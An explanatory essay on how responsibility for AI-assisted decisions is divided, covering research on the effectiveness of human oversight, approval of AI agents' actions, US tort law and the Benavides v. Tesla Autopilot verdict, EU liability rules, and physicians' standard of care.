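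Green illustrates step 4 with the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the technology also blamed the people using it. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that the chief and the companies were more responsible for the arrest than the officers, who were closest to it, which makes the officers an example of the moral crumple zone.

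If the officers knew about the 96% error rate, they had a very good reason not to arrest anyone based on a match, and the chief's bad decision to use the system doesn't make their decision any better. Green's example shows that the department should have punished others as well, but not that it was wrong to punish the officers.

Green also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis*. The court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court's reassurance means nothing. This is a little unfair, since a score that didn't change Loomis's sentence could properly change someone else's.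 But he is right that telling judges to use their discretion doesn't help them recognise a bad score.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence as more mixed than Green suggests. In some studies, operators caught an automated system's errors, and better designs can help them do so. In one design, the machine produces a set of possible answers that has a high, known probability of containing the right one. If the set contains only one answer, that answer is used. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people chose more accurately from such a set than from all the options.

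*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework in which oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. This depends on whether the system's errors are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them, and whether the available interventions work. If that is right, step 2 is too general, because the same radiologist may be a good overseer with 60 seconds per scan and a poor one with 20.

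Green allows for some improvement, and his proposal requires organisations to prove that their oversight works. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to give a written justification for using it at all and evidence that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He wants the evidence to come from experiments, preferably with members of the public first and then with the professionals who will use the system. A clinic following this approach would test its 20-second schedule on scans that the AI gets wrong before adopting the schedule for patients.

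One of his objections would remain even if overseers caught every mistake. Critics of police facial recognition often object to the surveillance itself, and an accurate system with careful operators might only make that surveillance harder to argue against.

### Does the human improve the result?

Green points out that organisations often buy an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to see how often this kind of partnership works. Most of the AI systems were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a preprint covering 420 papers, repeated the analysis for generative AI.

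Both reviews measure differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive *g* means the human and AI together did better.

| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but the pair usually does worse than the better of the two working alone. In the 2024 review, the pair outperformed both when the human was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

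Two tasks from the same study show the difference. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they were right 69% of the time. When people had to identify birds, they scored 81% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI.

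The 2026 figures warrant some caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and results varied greatly between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, chose which to include and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the result is close to the earlier one, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies.

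These results weigh against a policy that gives a human the final decision on every task. But they don't show that a human overseer is useless whenever the AI is more accurate, because oversight is supposed to reduce harm and some errors are worse than others. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and makes 20 errors, of which 5 are missed cancers and 15 are false alarms. A radiologist reviews its answers, catches four of the missed cancers and adds ten false alarms. The number of errors rises from 20 to 26, so her review would look harmful in an experiment that measured only accuracy. Most patients would still want it, because it reduces the number of missed cancers from five to one.

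The human overseer may also be more useful doing part of the task herself. In the 2026 review, pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. The review can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee a system effectively if and only if she has the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Each is a matter of degree, and how much of each she needs depends on the job.

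The radiologist has the **power to intervene**, because no report goes out until she signs it and she can change the AI's answer in a second. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work. If a manager quietly reversed her overrides to keep referrals down, she would have only a pseudo-option. A reprimand for working slowly would leave her with a real option but make it unattractive. Time pressure can remove the power to intervene only in extreme cases, such as when the software accepts an override for just a split second.

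Her **access to the facts** is much weaker. She needs to know that the AI may be wrong about this scan, and working that out takes longer than 20 seconds when the tumour is faint. She can't tell from the AI's general error rate which scans to worry about. The clinic could improve her access by giving her longer slots or hiding the AI's mark until she has read the scan.

**Self-control** means she can choose a course of action and carry it out, including keeping her attention on the job. A fast decision can still be self-controlled. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a worker who hits a stop button at the last moment to keep a robot from injuring someone. So the 20 seconds don't by themselves take away the radiologist's self-control, but exhaustion might. After several hours at 180 scans an hour, a normal person may be unable to stop her mind from wandering.

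Her **intentions** fit the role if she wants to prevent harm and gives proper weight to the other interests involved. A bonus for speed works against those intentions, and so can a sensible-looking rule. Sterz and colleagues suggest that if overseers have to file a report each time they override the system, some will accept a bad answer because they don't think they can justify the override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, suggests that more satisfying work could encourage better intentions, though it won't stop someone who means harm.

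According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also what make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. An overseer who meant well but couldn't be effective therefore wasn't morally responsible for the failure. This means a clinic can't admit that its oversight could never have worked and also blame the radiologist for its failure.

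On this account, an overseer who lacks enough knowledge has an excuse, even if she could easily have got that knowledge. This would include the radiologist who deleted the developer's warning unread. The account's knowledge condition should also cover what the overseer should have known, as the ordinary knowledge condition does.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as sending messages or changing files, and may ask the user to approve some of them. The user then acts as an overseer, often without the title or any training for the role.

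Suppose the clinic's secretary uses an agent that books appointments, sends letters and updates records. It asks for her approval 200 times a day, and two of the requests are mistakes. If she spent a minute on each request, she would need 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, or 100 minutes for every mistake she caught. If she approved everything without looking, she would make the right choice 99% of the time.

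Her approval rate would be 99% if she checked every request perfectly and 100% if she never looked, so it would be little help in telling which she was doing. The same problem arises in a drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026). Overseers who could only accept or refuse a single option refused it about 3% of the time, but the option was right in nine of the ten trials.

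This arrangement predictably leads people to approve requests by habit. Sterz and colleagues cite the term "learned carelessness" for what can happen when someone stops paying attention to a reliable system and nothing goes wrong for a while. They note that turning to other work is rational when a system performs well. A developer that sends the secretary 200 requests a day can expect her to stop reading them.

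Her click makes her a cause of what follows, because the agent wouldn't have acted without it, and it may also be her job to answer for the action. But the click doesn't show that she made a judgement. Nor does it transfer the developer's responsibility to her or undo anything the developer or the clinic did wrong.

Her share of the blame depends largely on what she would have learned by reading the request. If it asked whether to delete all of last year's patient records, reading it would have taken two seconds, and habit is a poor excuse for not doing so. If it instead asked whether to send a letter to a named patient, and the agent had confused two patients with the same name, nothing in the request would have alerted her. She would have had to open both records, and she couldn't do that for 200 requests a day and still do her own work. Most of the blame for that letter belongs to whoever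 designed the requests or decided that she should handle so many.

The developer could have the agent ask only about actions that are costly or hard to undo. If this left ten requests a day, including both mistakes, she could spend a minute on each. She would have little excuse for approving a mistake that a minute's check would have revealed. The developer would have to answer for its choice of which actions go ahead without her approval.

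She might also give the agent standing permission for one kind of action, such as sending appointment reminders. This can be more responsible than approving each reminder by habit, because she can think properly about a single decision. If a reminder later went to the wrong patient, she could defend the permission if she had first checked a month of reminders and found no mistakes, but not if she had given it on the first morning to make the requests stop.

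## How the law divides liability among user, deployer and maker

A patient whose cancer went undetected needs money for her treatment and lost earnings, regardless of who is morally to blame. To win damages, she must have a legal ground for suing each party, and the court then needs a rule for dividing the damages. This section covers American law, which varies by state, except where another country is mentioned.

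### Grounds for suing

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that harms somebody to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what more care would have cost. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

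Suppose a minute of the radiologist's time costs $3, and the average error costs patients $1,000, because many errors do little lasting harm. A full check cuts the chance of error by 0.06, so on average it prevents $60 of harm for $3. By this test, a clinic that leaves no time for the check is negligent. If the average error cost only $20, the check would prevent $1.20 of harm, and skipping it would be reasonable.

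The patient must also show that the carelessness caused her loss, usually by showing that this is more likely than not. A full check would have prevented 6 in 10 of the errors the radiologist makes by accepting the AI's answer at once, so on those figures alone the patient might narrowly succeed and be compensated for her whole loss. If it would have prevented only 4 in 10, she might get nothing. Courts are wary of deciding cases on statistics alone, though, and some award compensation for part of the loss when negligence took away a patient's chance of recovery.

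A claim for a *product defect* falls under strict liability, so it doesn't require proof that the maker was careless. The defect may be a manufacturing error that affects one item or a bad design that affects them all. Florida courts use two tests for design defects, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

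An AI aid isn't defective just because it is sometimes wrong, so the patient would do better to point to an alternative design, such as a display that shows which "clear" marks are uncertain. If the developer had built that display and dropped it because it made the product look less impressive, the patient would have a strong case under the second test. But she might first have to persuade the court that the software is a product, a question American courts have not settled.

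A maker can also be liable for *failure to warn*. If the developer knows that its AI often misses tumours behind the collarbone, it should warn the clinics. Florida law requires no warning about obvious or known dangers, and the lack of a warning must have contributed to the harm. If the radiologist had already read about the collarbone problem in a journal, the lack of a warning probably didn't cause the miss.

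Finally, under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence, so the clinic could have to pay for the radiologist's carelessness as well as for its own schedule. Employers generally aren't liable for the negligence of independent contractors, so if the radiologist were self-employed and read scans from home for several clinics, the patient would probably have to sue her directly or prove that the clinic was negligent too. The AI isn't an employee either, so its wrong answer doesn't automatically make the clinic liable.

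### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Suppose the patient loses $100,000. She had ignored two letters asking her to come back for another scan, so the jury assigns her 10% of the fault. It assigns 20% to the self-employed radiologist, 30% to the clinic and 40% to the developer.

Under *contributory negligence*, the old common-law rule, a claimant who was at all at fault recovers nothing. A few American jurisdictions, including Maryland and Virginia, still follow it. The others use *comparative fault*, which reduces a claimant's damages by her percentage of fault, so if she was 10% at fault for a $100,000 loss, she recovers $90,000. The "pure" version applies this reduction however large her share. Most states use a modified version, which bars her claim if her share is at least half or, in some of those states, more than half. If she were 60% at fault, she would recover $40,000 under the pure rule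 and nothing under the modified one.

The rules on who pays the $90,000 also differ, which matters most when a defendant can't pay. Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share, so the radiologist pays $20,000, the clinic $30,000 and the developer $40,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient can collect the whole $90,000 from any one of them, and whoever pays can then claim the others' shares from them.

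| Rule | Patient receives if everyone can pay | Patient receives if the developer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |
| Comparative fault with several liability | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Comparative fault with joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |

Because the developer is bankrupt, the clinic might pay the full $90,000 and recover only $20,000 from the radiologist. It would then bear $70,000 of the loss, although it was only 30% at fault. A compromise is to divide the developer's unpaid $40,000 among everyone else, including the patient, in proportion to their fault. The patient would bear $6,667 of it, the radiologist $13,333 and the clinic $20,000, so the patient would receive $83,333.

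Joint and several liability makes careless defendants rather than the victim bear the risk that one of them can't pay. That seems right when the victim did nothing wrong, but it can be hard on a defendant who was 1% at fault and is the only one with money. Many states have restricted the rule for this reason. The rule also gives a clinic a reason to check that a small AI company is insured before buying from it.

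If the radiologist were an employee, the clinic would have to cover her share, and its bill under several liability would rise from $30,000 to $50,000. The patient would receive the same total but would no longer depend on the radiologist having money or insurance.

A settlement can also leave part of the loss unpaid. Suppose the radiologist pays $5,000 to settle before the trial. Where several liability applies, the jury may still assign her 20% of the fault, and the patient can't recover the other $15,000 of her share from anyone. Something similar happened, with much larger sums, in the best-known American case on a user's misplaced reliance on automation.

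### The crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, to his home in Key Largo. He was using Autopilot, which could steer and control the car's speed but required him to watch the road at all times. He was never excused from driving, as a person is under the UK's rules for self-driving cars until the car signals her to take over.

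Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the largely undisputed facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on the two-lane road near McGee's home, but he pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62. About a minute before the crash, he got a visual alert that the cruise control would not brake. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and didn't brake. It went through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

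McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later agreed that watching for stop signs was his job and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, that would have given him about 11 seconds. But he also testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 Autopilot "strikeouts" for not paying attention. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* explains that a strikeout disabled Autopilot only until the driver shifted the car into park and back into drive. McGee often did this and kept driving. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

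Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autopilot's steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads. But it let them switch the feature on elsewhere, including on the road where McGee crashed.

### What each side argued

Angulo and Benavides's estate sued Tesla. They argued that the car's design was defective because it lacked three features:

- geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road
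- a camera to check that he was watching the road
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

One of the plaintiffs' experts also thought that a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs also pointed to Tesla's publicity, including a video that had claimed the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, although there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

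In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He was speeding in the dark, with his foot on the accelerator, while he felt around for a phone. Tesla said its car met or exceeded every industry standard and that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The Chamber of Commerce adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make a car stop for hazards that aren't there and be hit from behind.

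The state of the industry is relevant because Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the maker built the product. But a whole industry can be careless, as *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) shows. After two tugs lost their barges in a storm, Judge Hand held the tugs' owner responsible for not equipping them with working radios that could have received weather warnings, although most tug companies didn't supply them. It also matters which missing feature the jury had in mind. Braking for a vehicle parked off the road may have been beyond any carmaker's ability in 2019, but Tesla could have lengthened the lockout just by keeping Autopilot switched off for longer.

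Tesla's argument about causation is stronger. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, and that restricting where Autopilot worked wouldn't have stopped him from accelerating. A driver who has to steer may be less willing to bend down for a phone, but nobody can be sure what McGee would have done. Judge Bloom left the question to the jury.

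Tesla also described McGee as an extreme case, and a maker can't design for every reckless customer. But Tesla's system had recorded his inattention 23 times, so his misuse on that drive was easier to foresee than that of a driver with no such record. The company had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

The claim about warnings was weaker. The manual was clear, and each time a driver switched on Autopilot's steering, the car displayed a message to keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025), the plaintiffs argued in part that the manual's warnings were inadequate because they were hard to access. The Chamber of Commerce replies that Tesla didn't need to warn anyone that looking for a phone on the floor at 62 mph is dangerous. That is true, but McGee's mistake was to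 think Autopilot would stop for a parked car, and it is much less obvious that it might not.

### The verdict

The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million before the trial, but Tesla refused, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2025, the jury put McGee's share of the responsibility at 67% and Tesla's at 33%. It set the compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the victims' losses, at $129 million. Tesla's share was

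0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

About $23.1 million of this was for Angulo and $19.5 million for Benavides's estate.

McGee won't pay his 67% share, $86.43 million, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). He had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum and was not a defendant. Tesla doesn't have to pay that share either, because Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability. That rule would have let the plaintiffs seek the whole $129 million from Tesla, less any credit for McGee's settlement.

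Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the Tesla drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. If McGee, the driver in this crash, had suffered a $100,000 injury, he could have recovered $33,000, because Florida still had pure comparative fault in 2019. Florida has since adopted modified comparative fault for most cases, so he would now get nothing. The same design can therefore cost its maker far more when it injures a bystander than when it injures the inattentive user.

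The jury also awarded $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. This brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

### The fight over the punishment

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. In February 2026 she upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla then appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858).

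The punitive award looks easier to attack than the finding of liability. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group supporting Tesla, notes that the plaintiffs tried the case entirely on strict-liability theories, which don't require fault. Punitive damages in Florida require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The group argues that Tesla's conduct fell far short of that standard, because the company met industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse and was less to blame than McGee. It also cites *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, a 2025 ruling in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash.

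A company can meet industry standards and still behave badly, for example by encouraging customers to trust a system more than it knows they should. In Marquette Law School's view, Tesla's exaggeration of what Autopilot could do and its history of crashes were important to the award, as were suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. Tesla says the account of deleted data is false, and that the court had already rejected the plaintiffs' claim that the company destroyed evidence in bad faith.

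The two sides also disagree about whether the cap on punitive damages should be based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages or the full amount. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Using Tesla's share, the cap would be $127.71 million, well below the punitive award. Judge Bloom instead used the victims' full $129 million, which puts the cap at $387 million, well above the award. The Chamber of Commerce objects that, under this method, a defendant who was 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

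Using only the defendant's share has an odd effect too. If McGee had also been drunk and the jury had put his share at 90%, Tesla's share of the compensation would have been $12.9 million and its cap $38.7 million, even though the car and the company's conduct would have been the same. Still, Tesla seems to have the better precedent. According to both supporting briefs, the Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the defendant's reduced share in *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2023).

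Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages here to the amount of compensation it owes. The possible results on appeal are far apart:

| If the appeal court | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| upholds the verdict | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| caps punishment at three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| caps punishment at Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
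| allows no punishment | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| finds Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The court could also order a new trial. The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The Eleventh Circuit has not yet ruled.

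### New rules in Colorado and Europe

In *Benavides*, the user and the deployer were the same person, since McGee drove his own car. When an employer or landlord uses an AI system to make decisions about other people, the deployer is a separate organisation and may disagree with the developer about who pays. For discrimination claims, Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, divides fault between developer and deployer, protects developers from liability for uses they didn't intend, and voids some indemnities.

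An *indemnity* is a promise in a contract to cover another party's losses. Suppose an AI system for screening job applicants discriminates against older people, and a court finds the developer 70% at fault and the employer 30%. If the sales contract made the employer indemnify the developer for everything, the employer would pay 100%, and the developer would have little financial reason to fix the system. Voiding such a clause makes each party pay for its own share of the fault. The protection for unintended uses favours the developer. A landlord who used the same system to choose tenants would have a hard time blaming a developer that had built it only for hiring.

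The European Union has taken a different approach for physical injuries. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, a court can presume either one once she has shown that it is likely.

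Under the Directive, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the victim, but the victim's own fault may. If the AI aid in the $100,000 example were defective, the patient could therefore claim $90,000 from the developer, which would have to pursue the clinic and the radiologist for their shares under national law. Several liability would limit her claim against the developer to $40,000.

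The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data. It doesn't compensate people for discrimination alone, so a rejected job applicant would need another kind of claim. The Directive also doesn't make a clinic liable merely for using a defective product.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a European patient who wants to sue the clinic over its 20-second schedule must rely on her own country's rules.

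Makers can also argue in their defence that users should check what an AI tells them. A Munich court rejected this defence in June 2026, when it ruled against Google. Other German courts don't have to follow the ruling, but there are good reasons to doubt the defence. A company that offers quick answers to save people the trouble of searching can't expect them to repeat the search every time. And when a user's failure to check injures someone else, as it did the radiologist's patient, the injured person has no chance to check the AI's answer.

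The defence is more reasonable when the product is designed to have its output checked and the user has agreed to check it. A developer might sell its AI aid on the condition that a radiologist reads every scan for a full minute. If a clinic agreed to this and then scheduled 20 seconds per scan, the developer could fairly say that the clinic had broken the agreement. But if the developer also advertised that its product let one radiologist do the work of three, it would have encouraged the rushed reading that its own terms prohibited.

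### Strict liability or negligence?

Strict liability for harm caused by an AI system has two main attractions. Victims don't have to prove that someone was careless with a system they can't examine, and the liable party has a reason to reduce every risk it can, including risks that courts haven't considered.

The clinic's figures show the second effect. A full check costs $3 a scan and leaves a 4% risk of error, which costs patients an average of $40 a scan. If the clinic is liable only for negligence and does the checks, it pays $3 a scan and the patients bear the $40. Under strict liability, the clinic bears all $43. In both cases, it will do the checks, because skipping them could cost it $100 a scan.

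Suppose a better AI costs $10 more per scan and would cut the remaining errors from 4% to 2%, saving patients $20. A strictly liable clinic will buy it, because it saves $20 by spending $10. A clinic that is liable only for negligence gains nothing by buying it unless courts decide that reasonable clinics must have it, which may take years.

The usual objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful products. The Chamber of Commerce calls large verdicts against companies with new technology an "innovation tax" and suggests that Tesla might have reduced its risk of liability by offering no driver assistance at all. The Chamber and the insurers who joined its brief have an interest in the matter, but the worry is real. Suppose careful radiologists without AI err on 12% of scans, an AI aid would cut this to 10%, and each error costs the patient $1,000 on average. The aid would save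 patients an average of $20 a scan. Nobody is liable for the careful radiologists' errors, because they weren't negligent, but a developer that is strictly liable for every error made with its product would pay an average of $100 a scan. It might decide not to sell the product, leaving patients worse off.

Product-liability law avoids much of this by requiring a defect, so the developer pays only if the AI was less safe than it should have been. But deciding how safe it should have been raises many of the same questions as a negligence case, such as what a better design would have cost. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs didn't have to prove that Tesla was careless, but they needed expert witnesses to show that the car should have had other features. The verdict came more than six years after the crash.

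### How each rule affects users' care

Strict liability for the maker could make users less careful, depending mostly on whether they still have to pay for their own carelessness. If the patient can collect everything from the developer, and the developer never pursues the clinic, the clinic can keep its 20-second slots at the developer's expense. If each party pays its own share, the developer has a reason to improve the AI, and the clinic still has a reason to lengthen the slots.

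The effect on the radiologist herself is probably smaller. If she is an employee, the clinic or an insurer will usually pay the damages. She is more likely to be careful because she cares about her patients and wants to keep her job and licence than because she fears having to pay. A rule that makes the clinic pay more could still affect her indirectly by persuading the clinic to give her more time.

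Drivers have an even stronger reason to be careful, because they may be killed. McGee took that risk to pick up a phone. He probably would have done the same if he had known that Tesla would escape liability for the crash. He might have behaved differently if Autopilot had stayed off for the rest of the journey after his last strikeout, and only Tesla could have made that change.

Negligence law gives users a direct reason to take care, since they are liable only if they don't. It also gives makers a reason to collect evidence that users were careless. A developer may find it cheaper to print warnings and have users click "I have checked this result" than to design a system whose errors users can spot. If courts accept those clicks as proof that the user was at fault, the developer will save money without protecting any patients.

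### Five layers of human choice

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes using existing legal principles to trace AI harms back to decisions that people made. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes the five layers of choice in his 2026 proposal. In the radiologist's case, they might look like this:

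| Layer | Example of a choice |
|---|---|
| Objective | The developer rewards the AI for overall accuracy, although missed cancers do more harm than false alarms |
| Training and alignment | It trains the AI on scans with few tumours behind the collarbone |
| Deployment | The clinic uses the AI on every scan and allows 20 seconds for each |
| User's instructions | The radiologist changes a setting so that the AI marks fewer scans as suspicious |
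| Care after deployment | The developer hears about missed tumours and waits six months to investigate |

At each layer, Hilbert would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility. If the kind of failure was foreseeable, a company couldn't escape liability by showing that nobody had predicted the particular wrong answer. But no one would be liable merely for being part of the chain.

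This checklist is useful to an investigator who might otherwise look only at the radiologist who signed off, but it covers users' actions less completely. The fourth layer includes a user's instructions and attempts to manipulate the system, such as tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice. The radiologist may have given the AI no instructions. Her mistake was to accept its answer, and an investigator would have to broaden the fourth layer or add a sixth to include that.

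Hilbert says that his method can't calculate precise shares of fault from a model's behaviour, so a jury would still have to choose the percentages. The five layers don't count for 20% each, and a developer that made choices in three of them isn't automatically more at fault than a clinic that made one very bad choice.

When several companies' decisions combine to cause a harm that can't be divided among them, Hilbert looks to Superfund, the American hazardous waste cleanup law, under which one polluter can sometimes have to pay for the whole cleanup. He also suggests a presumption that, once foreseeable harm has occurred, could require a company to show it had taken adequate care. A developer could rebut this presumption with good safety records but would struggle without any.

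Hilbert's approach would treat someone who deliberately bypasses reasonable safeguards differently from someone who suffers harm during ordinary use. This should encourage users to take care where they have a real choice, since they would remain responsible for switching off a warning or using a system on patients it wasn't designed for. The Superfund model could weaken that incentive if the victim collected full damages from a large developer that didn't think it worth suing the user for her share. The presumption of fault would put more pressure on the clinic if it applied to deployers as well as developers, because the clinic would have to show that it had taken adequate care and explain why it thought 20 seconds was long enough to read a scan.

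## Professionals who follow or override AI advice

The patient might also sue the radiologist herself. The court would ask whether a competent radiologist in her position would have read the scan as she did. This test is called the *standard of care*, and versions of it apply to lawyers, engineers and other professionals. Missing a tumour isn't negligent in itself, because an expert witness may persuade the jury that most good radiologists would have missed it.

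Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* that American courts traditionally judged doctors by custom, meaning what other doctors actually do, but that some now ask what a reasonable doctor would do. The difference could decide the radiologist's case. If most clinics allow 20 seconds a scan, she can say that her colleagues also accept the AI's answers without a full check, which is a good defence where courts follow custom. Under the newer test, the patient can reply that the whole profession reads scans too fast, just as most tug companies in Judge Hand's day were careless about radios.

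### When harm leads to liability

If a doctor follows correct AI advice or overrides wrong advice, the patient is not harmed and has nothing to sue for. Harm arises when the doctor follows wrong advice or overrides correct advice.

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analyses which of these doctors would be liable under American law. Its example is a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses an AI system to recommend a dose of chemotherapy, which may be the standard dose or an unusual one.

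| What the doctor does | AI recommends the standard dose | AI recommends an unusual dose |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | No harm | No harm |
| Overrides wrong advice | No harm | No harm |
| Follows wrong advice | Harm, probably not liable | Harm, probably liable |
| Overrides right advice | Harm, probably liable | Harm, probably not liable |

The doctor is probably liable if she gave an unusual dose and probably not if she gave the standard one, regardless of what the AI recommended.

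This analysis fits treatments better than scans, because radiologists have a standard method for reading a scan but no standard answer. The radiologist followed wrong advice, so her liability depends on whether a competent colleague would have looked more closely. If she had overridden a correct "suspicious" mark, the patient could argue that the tumour must have been visible, since the AI found it. That argument isn't conclusive, because an AI may detect patterns that no human reader would notice.

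### How the standard could change

The standard of care depends largely on what doctors do, so it can change as more of them follow AI advice. American courts often protect a doctor who follows a practice that a respectable minority of the profession accepts. Once a respectable minority of cancer specialists follow the AI's unusual doses, others who do so will have a defence if the advice is wrong. Doctors who keep to the standard dose will still be protected, because plenty of their colleagues do too. Ignoring the AI will become negligent only when hardly any competent doctor would do it.

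In a passage quoted by HealthExec, Price and colleagues expect relying on AI to become a legal defence for doctors well before they are liable for rejecting its advice. In between, a doctor would be fairly safe from liability whether they followed the advice or not. The timing would also vary by tool. AI might become standard for adults' mammograms while it is still experimental for children's scans.

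*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes that doctors might eventually be negligent for not using AI at all, and raises the concern that they would feel pressure to defer to it. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau have argued that such pressure could make doctors lose the skills they would need to notice if the AI got worse.

### The doctor's dilemma

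Doctors already worry about being blamed whether they follow AI advice or override it. One British GP quoted in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* feared a patient would sue him for "not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". A doctor interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a psychiatrist trusted a machine and the patient then committed suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

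The law doesn't treat both following and overriding AI advice as wrong in the same case, and a doctor with good reasons for her decision should be safe from liability even if it turns out badly. But a jury judges her decision knowing an outcome that she didn't know when she made it. If she overrides the AI, it also leaves a record of the advice she rejected, whereas a radiologist working alone who dismisses a faint shadow may leave no sign that anyone suspected it.

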